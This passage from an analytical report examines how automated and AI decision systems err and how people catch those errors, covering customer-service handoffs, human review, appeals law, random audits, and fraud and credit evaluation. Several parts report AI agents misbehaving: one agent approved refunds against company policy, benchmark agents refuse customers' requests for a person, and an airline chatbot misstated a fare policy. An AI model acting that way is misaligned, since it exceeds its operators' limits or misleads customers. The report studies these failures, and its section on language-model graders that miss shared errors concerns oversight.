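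Few benchmarks test routing itself. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes it in one task, but that task has only 50 questions across six categories. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) tests a related skill, picking the right standard answer to a customer's question. Adding a language model raised the share of correct first choices from about 57% to about 81%, which still leaves roughly one customer in five with the wrong answer.

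A benchmark may also reward behaviour that customers dislike. The telecom policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) requires agents to transfer a customer to a person "if and only if" the agent cannot handle the request. An agent that follows this rule will refuse to transfer a customer who asks for a person if it can handle the request itself.

According to *Beyond IVR* (2026), existing benchmarks check whether an agent reaches the goal, not whether it follows the required steps. An agent that refunds the right customer without checking her identity could therefore pass. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) is stricter and can fail an agent for taking the right actions in the wrong order.

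*PersonaChatBench* (2026) has 132 customer-service cases, including 34 that the agent must pass to a person. In a pilot with one model, the simulated customer's behaviour changed the outcome only when the policy let the agent offer to send a refused request to a manager. If real customers behave similarly, such a policy may mainly help those willing to argue.

### Alibaba's experiment

The best field evidence comes from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment from August 2024 with 647 support workers and 680,676 chats. One group of workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, about 6% of all chats, and these workers handled the rest themselves. The other group handled every chat themselves.

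The AI reduced the average duration of the standard chats by 16.8%, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were about as likely as before to contact Taobao again about the same problem within seven days. Ratings for the supervising workers' other chats rose slightly, apparently because the workers could give them more attention.

The results depended on whether a person took over, and why. The table compares the chats that the AI started with similar chats that people handled throughout:

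| What happened | Share of AI chats | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software detected a request the AI couldn't handle | 44.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +6 percentage points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

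Software often noticed frustration only late in the chat, and workers who took over at that point sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that these workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the damage because every customer passed to these workers was already unhappy, while many of the similar chats that people handled may have gone smoothly.

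A containment rate counts chats that the AI finished alone as successes. These chats led to no more repeat contacts than human chats did, so the AI may have solved standard problems about as well as people, though customers who give up don't make repeat contact either. Human service was not a high standard, since 43% of chats across the whole experiment, nearly all of them handled by people, led to another contact about the same problem within a week.

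AI can also help with customer service without talking to customers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that support staff who received suggestions from an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour.

### Companies that changed their minds

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 support agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). Klarna began hiring freelance support staff, but still didn't replace most other employees who left.

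Such reversals may be common. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 business leaders, 74% of whom said they had shut down or rolled back an AI agent that dealt with customers. Sinch, which commissioned the survey, sells communications services to such companies. The main reasons were exposed personal data, false statements by the AI and a lack of records for auditors. Misrouting was not among them, perhaps because few companies count misrouted customers. The share reporting rollbacks was higher, at 81%, among firms with the most developed controls, which may notice more failures.

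### The agent that approved refunds

AI agents can also make errors in the customer's favour. CNBC reported that one customer-service agent approved refunds outside its company's policy. According to a summary by the Korean news site DigitalToday, the story comes from Suja Viswesan, a vice-president at IBM, who blamed unexpected situations rather than a technical defect. The story doesn't identify the company or the amount of money, and IBM doesn't appear to have published its own account. It is therefore weak evidence, and it doesn't show how often this happens.

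Customers have little reason to report a refund they weren't owed, but an auditor can find such refunds in the company's accounts, as with insurance claims paid by mistake.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is much better documented. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight, and a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable. As *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues, customers have no obvious reason to check what a company's own chatbot tells them.

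### When a wrong turn is cheap

Most routing errors do little harm. A customer who asks for a shop's opening hours and is sent its returns policy will notice at once and ask again. Delay is much more harmful when a thief is emptying an account, a family can't pay for heating or a patient describes chest pain to a clinic's booking line. People in distress may also describe the problem badly, which makes the software more likely to misroute them.

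*Act or Escalate?* (2026) offers a way to handle these cases differently. It compares the cost of a wrong action, $c_w$, with the cost of a person's time, $c_\ell$. If the software is right with probability *p*, and the person would get the case right, it should pass the case on when

$$(1-p)\,c_w > c_\ell$$

Suppose the software assigns a 95% probability to its classification of a message, and having a person look at the message costs $6. If the message is about a change of address and a mistake costs $20, the expected cost of letting the software act is $1, so it should go ahead. If the message might be about a stolen card and a mistake costs $800, the expected cost is $40, so a person should look at it.

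This works only if the software's confidence is realistic. *Act or Escalate?* found that some models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it, so a company that changes models needs to reset its threshold. The threshold also has to account for customers' losses, because a bank keeps the money its chatbot saves, while the customer may bear the loss. The CFPB cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per conversation, so saving $800 takes more than 1,100 conversations.

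California has chosen a simpler safeguard. From 1 January 2027, businesses must try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). That should help people who would otherwise give up, but it would help the customer with the stolen card only if the person who answered recognised the theft.

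## Do human reviewers and appeals catch the errors?

Reviewers and appeals probably correct only a minority of errors in most of these systems, because few wrong decisions reach a person who can recognise and change them.

Suppose software wrongly refuses 10,000 people. Staff open 30% of those cases, recognise the mistake in half of the cases they open, and have the authority to reverse 80% of the mistakes they recognise. The number they correct is

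$$10{,}000 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1{,}200$$

or 12%. Even if training helped the reviewers recognise every mistake they saw, they would correct only 2,400, because nobody opens the other 7,000 files.

### What a review needs in order to work

The share of wrong decisions that staff review depends on whether their queue includes cases the software rejected with high confidence or only borderline ones. Recognising a mistake takes time and, usually, information that the software didn't have. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it can't tell that an applicant's income dipped because of parental leave, but could find out by phoning the applicant.

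Reviewers also need real authority to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. The advisers changed fewer than one in 100 of the software's classifications.

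Reviewers who have time and authority may still not use them to protect the people affected. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from software designed to reduce bias, others from software that wasn't, and a third group received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

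### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's advice even when that advice is wrong. It can lead people to act on a false warning or miss a problem that the machine didn't flag.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer, with a suggested rating from software. The researchers had deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. No patient's treatment depended on the ratings, which may have made the doctors less careful than usual.

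*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect when experts gave their own answer first. They estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw the software's estimate and could revise their own. The main test was whether an estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the software 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

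The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of all assessments, including those where the software was right, so the figure can't be compared directly with the mammography results. But other research also suggests that the order matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before seeing it.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence or none. The review suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the advice, since online workers earn more by finishing quickly. An expert who has to clear a case every thirty seconds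 has much the same incentive, so the findings on experts are only partly reassuring.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to fix a wrong label if fixing it took extra work. A review screen that lets reviewers agree with one click but requires a written reason to disagree will therefore probably let more errors through.

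*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance on software when checking its answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch, but can otherwise increase it. A loan officer can easily check "The payslip on page 2 shows a lower income than the form", whereas "Similar customers tended to default" sounds informative but gives the officer nothing to look up.

### When people and software do better together

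*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI was more accurate. Adding a reviewer is therefore most likely to reduce accuracy in firms that automate because their software outperforms their staff.

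The result depends on how radiologists and software share the work. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a system in which software settled the mammograms it was confident about, 63% of the total, and left the rest to a radiologist. On data from screening sites that had not supplied training data, the software alone was less accurate than the radiologists, but the combination was more accurate than either. Compared with radiologists alone, it raised the share of cancers detected by 2.6 percentage points and the share of healthy women correctly cleared by one point. Some of the researchers worked for the software's maker, and a simulation on old records can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew that software had already removed the easy cases.

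In the Dratsch experiment, the software suggested an answer for every case. In the simulation, the radiologists read the difficult cases themselves, so a wrong suggestion couldn't sway them. But nobody corrected the cases that the software got wrong with high confidence.

Reviewers can also catch mistakes after seeing a score if they have information the software lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored each call for risk. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow these than correct ones, even when overriding the software required a supervisor's approval. Staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other evidence.

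### Flawed assumptions about oversight

The EDPS briefing, published in September 2025, lists 12 assumptions about human oversight that often turn out to be false. Five of them concern the reviewers directly:

| Assumption | What happened in practice |
|---|---|
| Staff know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country received scores for the risk of partner violence, often without enough training to interpret them |
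| Staff can take over at any moment | An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show |
| Staff have the authority to decide | The advisory group on England's 2020 exam grades could not change how the regulator applied its algorithm |
| Staff have the right intentions | Robodebt employees had targets that rewarded the number of debt notices, and many sent notices without a proper check |
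| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice on antidepressants did more damage when it came with a simple explanation |

Robodebt is closer to the usual problem with high-volume decisions than the example of the safety driver, who has only seconds to react. An underwriter could spend an hour on a loan if her employer allowed it. Robodebt staff could likewise have checked the debts, but their managers gave them reasons not to.

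Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) disputes the assumption that human oversight can make up for defective software. After examining 41 oversight policies, Green argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it can therefore make things worse. An agency can deploy a flawed algorithm because a person formally checks each result, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

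Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and then to submit both to public review. These requirements are demanding and could keep out software that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace. The Allegheny study also shows that oversight sometimes works. But Green's central demand for evidence seems right. An organisation that relies on reviewers to make its software safe should be able to show how many planted errors they catch.

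### When does the law call a decision automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule behind the Uber fine, bans fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

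The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so firms have a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer changes nothing. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* says, of the Uber fine, that routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to be enough to avoid the rule.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court closed another gap with its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21), which treats a credit score as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and the general method, but kept the weights secret and argued that only the bank had made a decision. If the court had agreed, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it had largely determined, and the bank would have been unable to explain it. The ruling gives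 applicants rights against the bureau, where correcting a mistake can help them with every lender that uses the score. Bureaus may still produce such scores if one of the three exceptions applies.

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the court set out what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach its result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

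An applicant can check a refusal for errors if she is told the specific reason, such as a missed payment in 2023, but not if she is told only her score, such as 512.

### Britain's looser rules

Britain replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make fully automated decisions on almost any lawful basis, though strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it, so British law now relies more on the person affected to object.

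The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and lets ministers define the phrase further. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, interprets the phrase in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this draft, the reviewer must be trained, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks don't count as meaningful involvement in the decisions that nobody checks, and neither does a promise to look at a case if the customer complains.

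The ICO has applied this to hiring. In *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, it describes an employer whose software ranks candidates. Managers interview those with the highest scores and reject the others manually, without considering every application. The ICO says these rejections are automated decisions even though a manager made the final click, so approving the software's shortlist doesn't count as reviewing the people left off it.

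Employers often make automated decisions without realising it. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's work on recruitment, describes a manager who was trained to review every score. In practice, he reads the candidates marked green, looks at some of those marked amber and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* reports that the ICO contacted 37 employers in 2025 and judged that 16 were probably making automated decisions, although most of the 37 thought it unlikely that they were. All 16 agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations. The ICO had picked employers that seemed likely to use automated tools, so the share among employers in general is probably lower.

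An employer can either review everyone or accept that its decisions are automated and offer the safeguards. The recruiter who read 100 of 2,000 ranked applications would need another 158 hours to review the rest. Offering the safeguards would take far less time. If 1% of the other 1,900 applicants contested their rejection, she would have 19 more applications to read, but the remaining 1,881 would still be unread.

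The ICO also excludes simple screening questions, such as whether a candidate has a required qualification, because the software only applies a rule a person set. A badly worded question could therefore reject thousands of qualified people without triggering these safeguards.

All this could still change. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that a statutory code will follow the guidance and is not expected to take effect until 2027.

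Spain's data protection authority has warned a company planning to rank job applicants with AI that its reviewers must reach an independent conclusion, not one that the score has already determined, according to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that European regulators will examine automated recruitment together in 2027. The EU's AI Act will separately require human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, but its requirements for these systems now start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

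### Who appeals, and why most people don't

Many people don't know there is anything to appeal. In *How are employers automating their recruitment processes?*, the ICO reports that most of the privacy information it reviewed was too vague for candidates to tell that software might be deciding their application. Many employers had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, but a candidate has little reason to use them if she believes a manager read her application and preferred someone else.

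Others know about the decision but not about their rights. In a 2023 survey by KFF, about 60% of insured American adults didn't know they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

When the sum is small, not appealing can be the sensible choice. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay a $150 bill, and an appeal has a 60% chance of success. The expected gain is $90. If the appeal takes four hours and the patient values her time at $25 an hour, it costs her $100, so she pays the bill. If every patient in her position reasoned the same way, the insurer could make the same mistake thousands of times and never hear about it. This may help explain why Cigna expected so few appeals against its PxDx denials.

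The people with the most errors to correct may not be the ones who find it easiest to appeal. American property tax offers good evidence because local governments use formulas to value large numbers of homes, and owners can appeal. In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), Avenancio-León and Howard found that Black and Hispanic homeowners paid 10–13% more property tax than others for the same local services. Yet in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, minority homeowners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and received smaller reductions when they won.

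An organisation that corrects its software only in response to appeals will therefore tend to fix the problems of confident, well-informed customers first. It could make appeals more representative by giving specific reasons for each decision, accepting a short reply instead of a long form, and letting charities or unions bring cases for people who wouldn't do so alone. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* says the British draft guidance would require organisations to explain what in a person's own case influenced the outcome, and not just repeat their privacy notice.

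### From one appeal to the cause

A successful appeal usually corrects one decision. Whether it also prevents the next mistake depends on what the organisation does with it afterwards.

Suppose a bank grants 200 appeals from refused loan applicants in a year. If staff record only "overturned", the mistakes will seem unrelated. If they also record why each decision was wrong, the bank may notice that 60 of the applicants had been on parental leave. It can then search its files for everyone it refused after a similar dip in income. If it finds 3,000 people, it can reconsider them all without waiting for them to complain, and change how the model treats parental leave.

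A successful appeal can lead to a corrected model and a review of past cases only if the appeals team can reach the people who control the model and somebody has the authority and budget to reopen old cases. Reopening 3,000 refusals costs much more than granting 60 appeals, so a manager may prefer to treat each complaint as an exception, as Australia's government did with Robodebt. Social media platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the EU, but that figure does not show how often they also fixed the rule or model responsible.

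One Instagram appeal did lead to scrutiny of the software that made the error. In October 2020, the software removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because some of the photographs showed nipples, which Instagram's rules allowed in such posts. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. Meta restored the post once the board took up the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The board still heard the case, ruled against Meta in January 2021 and recommended that it improve how its software recognises text in images, so that words such as "breast cancer" would count in a post's favour.

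Meta made the change that year. According to the Oversight Board, in one 30-day period in early 2023 Meta sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. Few of the users who posted them would have taken a case to the board themselves. They benefited because the board could demand an explanation of how the software had failed, and because it continued the case after the original user had her post back.

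## How can errors be found without reviewing every decision?

An organisation can estimate how often its software is wrong without relying on complaints. It can carefully re-decide a few thousand randomly chosen cases. Where nobody can tell the right answer from the file, as with a refused loan, it can approve some applications the software would refuse and see how they turn out.

### Random audits

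In a random audit, staff pick cases at random from all decisions of one kind. Experienced people decide each case again from the full file, without seeing the software's decision. They then compare the two decisions and count how often the software was wrong.

The number of cases they need, *n*, depends on the error rate they expect, *p*, and the margin of error they will accept, *m*:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

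The 1.96 gives 95% confidence, which means about 95 in 100 such audits would estimate the error rate to within the margin. Measuring an error rate near 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 cases. At 20 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours, or a month's work for about six people. The total number of decisions doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 cases are enough whether there are 500,000 decisions or 50 million. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

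Auditing a random sample of decisions can show roughly how many are wrong when appeals can't. From its appeals, the insurer with 1,000,000 denials knew only that between 6,000 and 996,000 denials were wrong. If auditors re-decided 3,000 randomly chosen denials and found 450 wrong, the insurer could estimate that roughly 137,000 to 163,000 of all its denials were wrong.

If auditors find no errors in a sample of *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate a sample of that size has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. With 300 cases and no errors, the limit is about 1%, so a firm that makes a million decisions a month could be getting about 10,000 of them wrong.

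Small groups need their own samples. A group that makes up 1% of cases supplies only about 30 of the 3,000, and if two of those 30 are wrong, the group's true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Auditors could draw 1,000 cases from the group, which would measure a 10% error rate to within about two points. They would then weight the group by its real 1% share when calculating the overall rate.

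A random sample will usually miss very rare errors. In the earlier example of a million payments, the bank missed 100 frauds among the 989,110 payments it let through. A random sample of 3,000 of those payments would have about a 74% chance of containing no fraud. The bank would do better to sample more heavily just below its threshold, where missed fraud is more likely.

### When the auditors are wrong

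Auditors also make mistakes, and they disagree with each other. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied a large American company that assigned job applications to recruiters at random. After allowing for the type of job and its location, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. An audit by one of these recruiters would partly measure how strict that recruiter was.

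Two auditors can separately decide some of the same cases, with a third to settle disagreements. This costs more, but it shows how much of the apparent error rate comes from the auditors. Frequent disagreement may also mean that the organisation's policy is unclear.

Even careful auditors can badly misjudge the error rate when errors are rare. Suppose software gets 2% of cases wrong, and auditors recognise 80% of these errors but also object to 2% of the correct decisions. They will report an error rate of about 3.6%, and more than half of the decisions they object to will be correct.

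If the organisation knows how often its auditors are wrong, it can correct for this. With *q* for the reported rate, *c* for the share of real errors that auditors recognise and *f* for the share of correct decisions they object to, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{c - f}$$

In the example, (0.0356 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) gives the true 2%. To learn *c* and *f*, the organisation needs some cases where it is confident of the right answer.

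### Can language models do the auditing?

A language model could decide a million cases again for less than people charge to review a few thousand. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a model auditing another may approve the errors it was supposed to find. Kim and colleagues found this when they used language models to grade other models' answers. A grader marked a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same wrong answer, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models.

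Adding more graders helps less when they tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested a panel of ten language models and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, so the panel provided about as much information as 3.5 independent models. In up to 28% of the comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only if the researchers ignored the shared errors. The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different companies.

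Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a worse result when nine leading models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their nine votes were worth about two independent ones, and the best single model did at least as well as the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

A different type of software may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. Some of these may not have been mistakes, because the human raters who supplied the reference answers sometimes disagreed.

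All of these studies used questions or grading tasks, so they don't show how well a language model would audit a bank's credit scores. A scoring model that works from tables of figures may share fewer errors with a language model than another language model would, but an organisation should measure this before relying on it.

Suppose the bank believes that its AI auditor detects 80% of errors, but it detects only 40% because it makes the same mistakes in the other cases. It still flags 2% of correct decisions. It will report an error rate of 2.8%, which the bank will correct to about 1%, half the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) recommends building the grader's own error rates into the estimate, but those rates have to be measured first. A human audit of 3,000 cases would find about 60 errors, enough to measure the share that the AI detects to within about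 ten points. The AI could then search the remaining cases for more errors of the kinds it detects, while people continue to audit a random sample.

### Letting some blocked payments through

An auditor who reviews a blocked payment often can't tell whether it was fraudulent, so the bank has to let through a random few of the payments it would otherwise block and wait to see which ones cardholders dispute.

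Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, describes how the payments company Stripe does this. In his simplest example, which uses invented numbers, the software blocks payments that score above 50 but lets a random 5% of them through. Each payment it lets through stands for 20 similar ones, so analysts give it a weight of 20:

| Score | Payments | Payments with a known outcome | Fraud found | Weight | Estimated fraud |
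|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 high-scoring payments that went through, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the software's precision is 80%. The other 1,000 were honest, which suggests that the software would normally block about 20,000 honest payments, a number the company could not otherwise know. The software flags an estimated 80,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

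A payment that scores 99 is almost certainly fraudulent, so letting it through costs money and reveals little. Stripe therefore lets through more payments just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores. It weights each payment it lets through by one divided by the probability of letting it through, so a payment with a 20% probability counts as five.

Estimates become unstable when the probability of letting a payment through is very small. If the company lets through one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one counts as 10,000 in the estimate. Stripe's estimates over a rolling 90 days jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left the period. Fraudsters also often try the same card several times, so the company needs to allow or block all the attempts together to avoid treating them as independent evidence.

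The company can use these records to test any number of new models and thresholds. Collecting them allows some extra fraud, for which Manapat suggests a fixed budget, such as $10,000 a month. But a shop that sells a television to a thief usually bears the loss, so a payment company that lets fraud through on purpose should reimburse whoever loses money.

*Virtual Control Group* (2022) proposes a cheaper alternative, estimating fraud among blocked payments from similar payments that went through. It tested the idea on two days of European card payments with a simulated blocking policy and found one matching method good enough to recommend. But a bank that blocks every payment of a certain kind has no similar completed payments to compare them with.

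### Loans to people who would have been refused

Lenders can also check their credit scoring by lending to some customers without scoring them. Kreditech did this with 1,967 customers, who defaulted 1.7 times as often as those it had accepted in the normal way, according to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*. The scores were therefore screening out real risk, though this doesn't show whether the threshold was set correctly.

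*Fighting Sampling Bias* also used randomly approved loans to check how well lenders can judge a model when they don't have such loans. Estimates based on accepted borrowers alone were typically off by about 0.12 in AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Another method includes refused applicants and fills in their missing outcomes many times at random, based on each applicant's estimated risk. Its estimates were off by about 0.01.

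Using refused applicants to train a better model helped much less: the best method raised the AUC from about 0.80 to 0.82. Better evaluation seems more valuable, and the researchers estimate that using it to choose how many applicants to accept could raise profits by about 8%. A lender without randomly approved loans could try the method, but would have no direct way to check whether it worked.

At the earlier figures of $400 earned on a good loan and $3,600 lost on a bad one, a lender would lose $800,000 by lending to 1,000 refused applicants of whom 70% repay. If it chose applicants just below its cut-off, of whom 88% repay, it would lose $80,000. It could also reduce the loss by making the loans smaller.

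Borrowers can lose too. In the first group, 300 people would default on loans the lender expected many of them not to repay, and the defaults could damage their credit records for years. This is a serious objection to approving people at random from the whole range of scores, but a much weaker one near the cut-off, where most borrowers would benefit from the loan.

For some decisions, exceptions are never acceptable. A ride platform shouldn't let a driver suspected of being drunk keep working to find out whether the suspicion was right. In other cases, the organisation would learn nothing from an exception. If an insurer pays a claim it would have denied, it still doesn't know whether the claim was valid, so it needs an audit instead.

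### Interviewing unfamiliar candidates

An employer can learn about the kinds of applicants it usually rejects by interviewing some of them. Li and colleagues tested software that selects some of these applicants for interview in order to learn about them, using 88,666 applications to one company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between 2016 and 2019. The company rejected about 95% of applicants based on their CVs and hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

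The researchers built two models from the 2016 and 2017 records and applied them to later applicants. The standard model chose the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted chance of being hired} + 1.96 \times \text{uncertainty}$$

Suppose a familiar kind of applicant has a predicted chance of 30%, with an uncertainty of two percentage points, and an unusual kind has a predicted chance of 25%, with an uncertainty of eight. With the bonus for uncertainty, their scores are about 34 and 41, so the unusual applicant gets the interview. The researchers added new results to each model's data after every 100 applications. If applicants of the unusual kind do badly, their predicted chance falls and their bonus shrinks.

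| Who chose the applicants | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Share of interviewed applicants hired |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models chose applicants far more likely to be hired than those chosen by recruiters. But the standard model more than halved the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model.

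These figures come from old records, not a live trial. Many applicants whom the models chose had never been interviewed, so Li and colleagues estimated their chances of being hired from the results of similar applicants who had. This method would overstate the models' success if recruiters had rejected people for good reasons missing from the data. To check for this, the study used the fact that recruiters were randomly assigned. Applicants who got past strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those who got past lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters were not spotting weaknesses that the data didn't show.

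The study also measures success by whether the company hired someone, so any bias in the company's interviews affects the results. The study has only limited evidence on how well people later did their jobs.

This kind of exploration doesn't replace random exceptions. The model always picks the applicants with the highest scores, so the others have no chance of an interview and analysts can't weight the results to represent them. An employer that wants to know how many good applicants it rejects also needs to interview a few of the others at random.

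### Starting small, with a rule for stopping

Before a new model takes over, a firm can give it a small random share of cases and leave the rest to the old system. The fault that caused 22,500 wrong decisions in 90 days would cause about 225 if the new model handled 1% of cases.

Managers should decide beforehand how many errors will stop the rollout and who has the authority to stop it. Suppose they will accept an error rate of 2%. They plan to audit 500 of the new model's decisions and stop if 17 or more are wrong. This rule will stop the rollout less than 3% of the time if the true rate is 2%, and more than 95% of the time if it is 5%. Without a rule, a manager who has promised to launch by June may find a reason to excuse each of the 17 errors.

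The plan should also include how often managers will look at the results. If they run a test ten times as the data accumulate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the risk of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. They can avoid this by using a stricter limit at each look.

Each stage has to last until the outcomes are known. HMRC's child benefit programme instead expanded before it had results from its early cases. A lender could wait two years for outcomes, so it may have to rely on early missed payments. A small stage will also probably miss a fault that affects one case in 10,000, and it can't show how fraudsters will respond once the new model handles every payment.

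### Drift and its false alarms

To detect drift, software compares current inputs and scores with those from when the model was trained. This check can run daily, but a change in the inputs doesn't necessarily make the model less accurate. Once outcomes are known, analysts can measure accuracy directly, for example by checking whether applicants with a predicted 90% chance of repaying still repay 90% of the time. These results often arrive too late to prevent much harm.

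*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), written by a team at the travel site Booking.com, distinguishes two causes of drift in fraud checks. Honest customers change their habits, and fraudsters change theirs to avoid detection. A sudden rise in bookings from a new country could have either cause.

Drift monitoring, like testing many groups, produces many false alarms. If a firm tests 200 inputs a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will get about two false alarms a day. High volume adds to the problem because even trivial changes become statistically significant. If a firm makes a million decisions a month and its approval rate goes from 70.0% to 70.2%, a standard test will detect the change, though probably nobody needs to investigate it. It is better to set alarms for changes large enough to matter.

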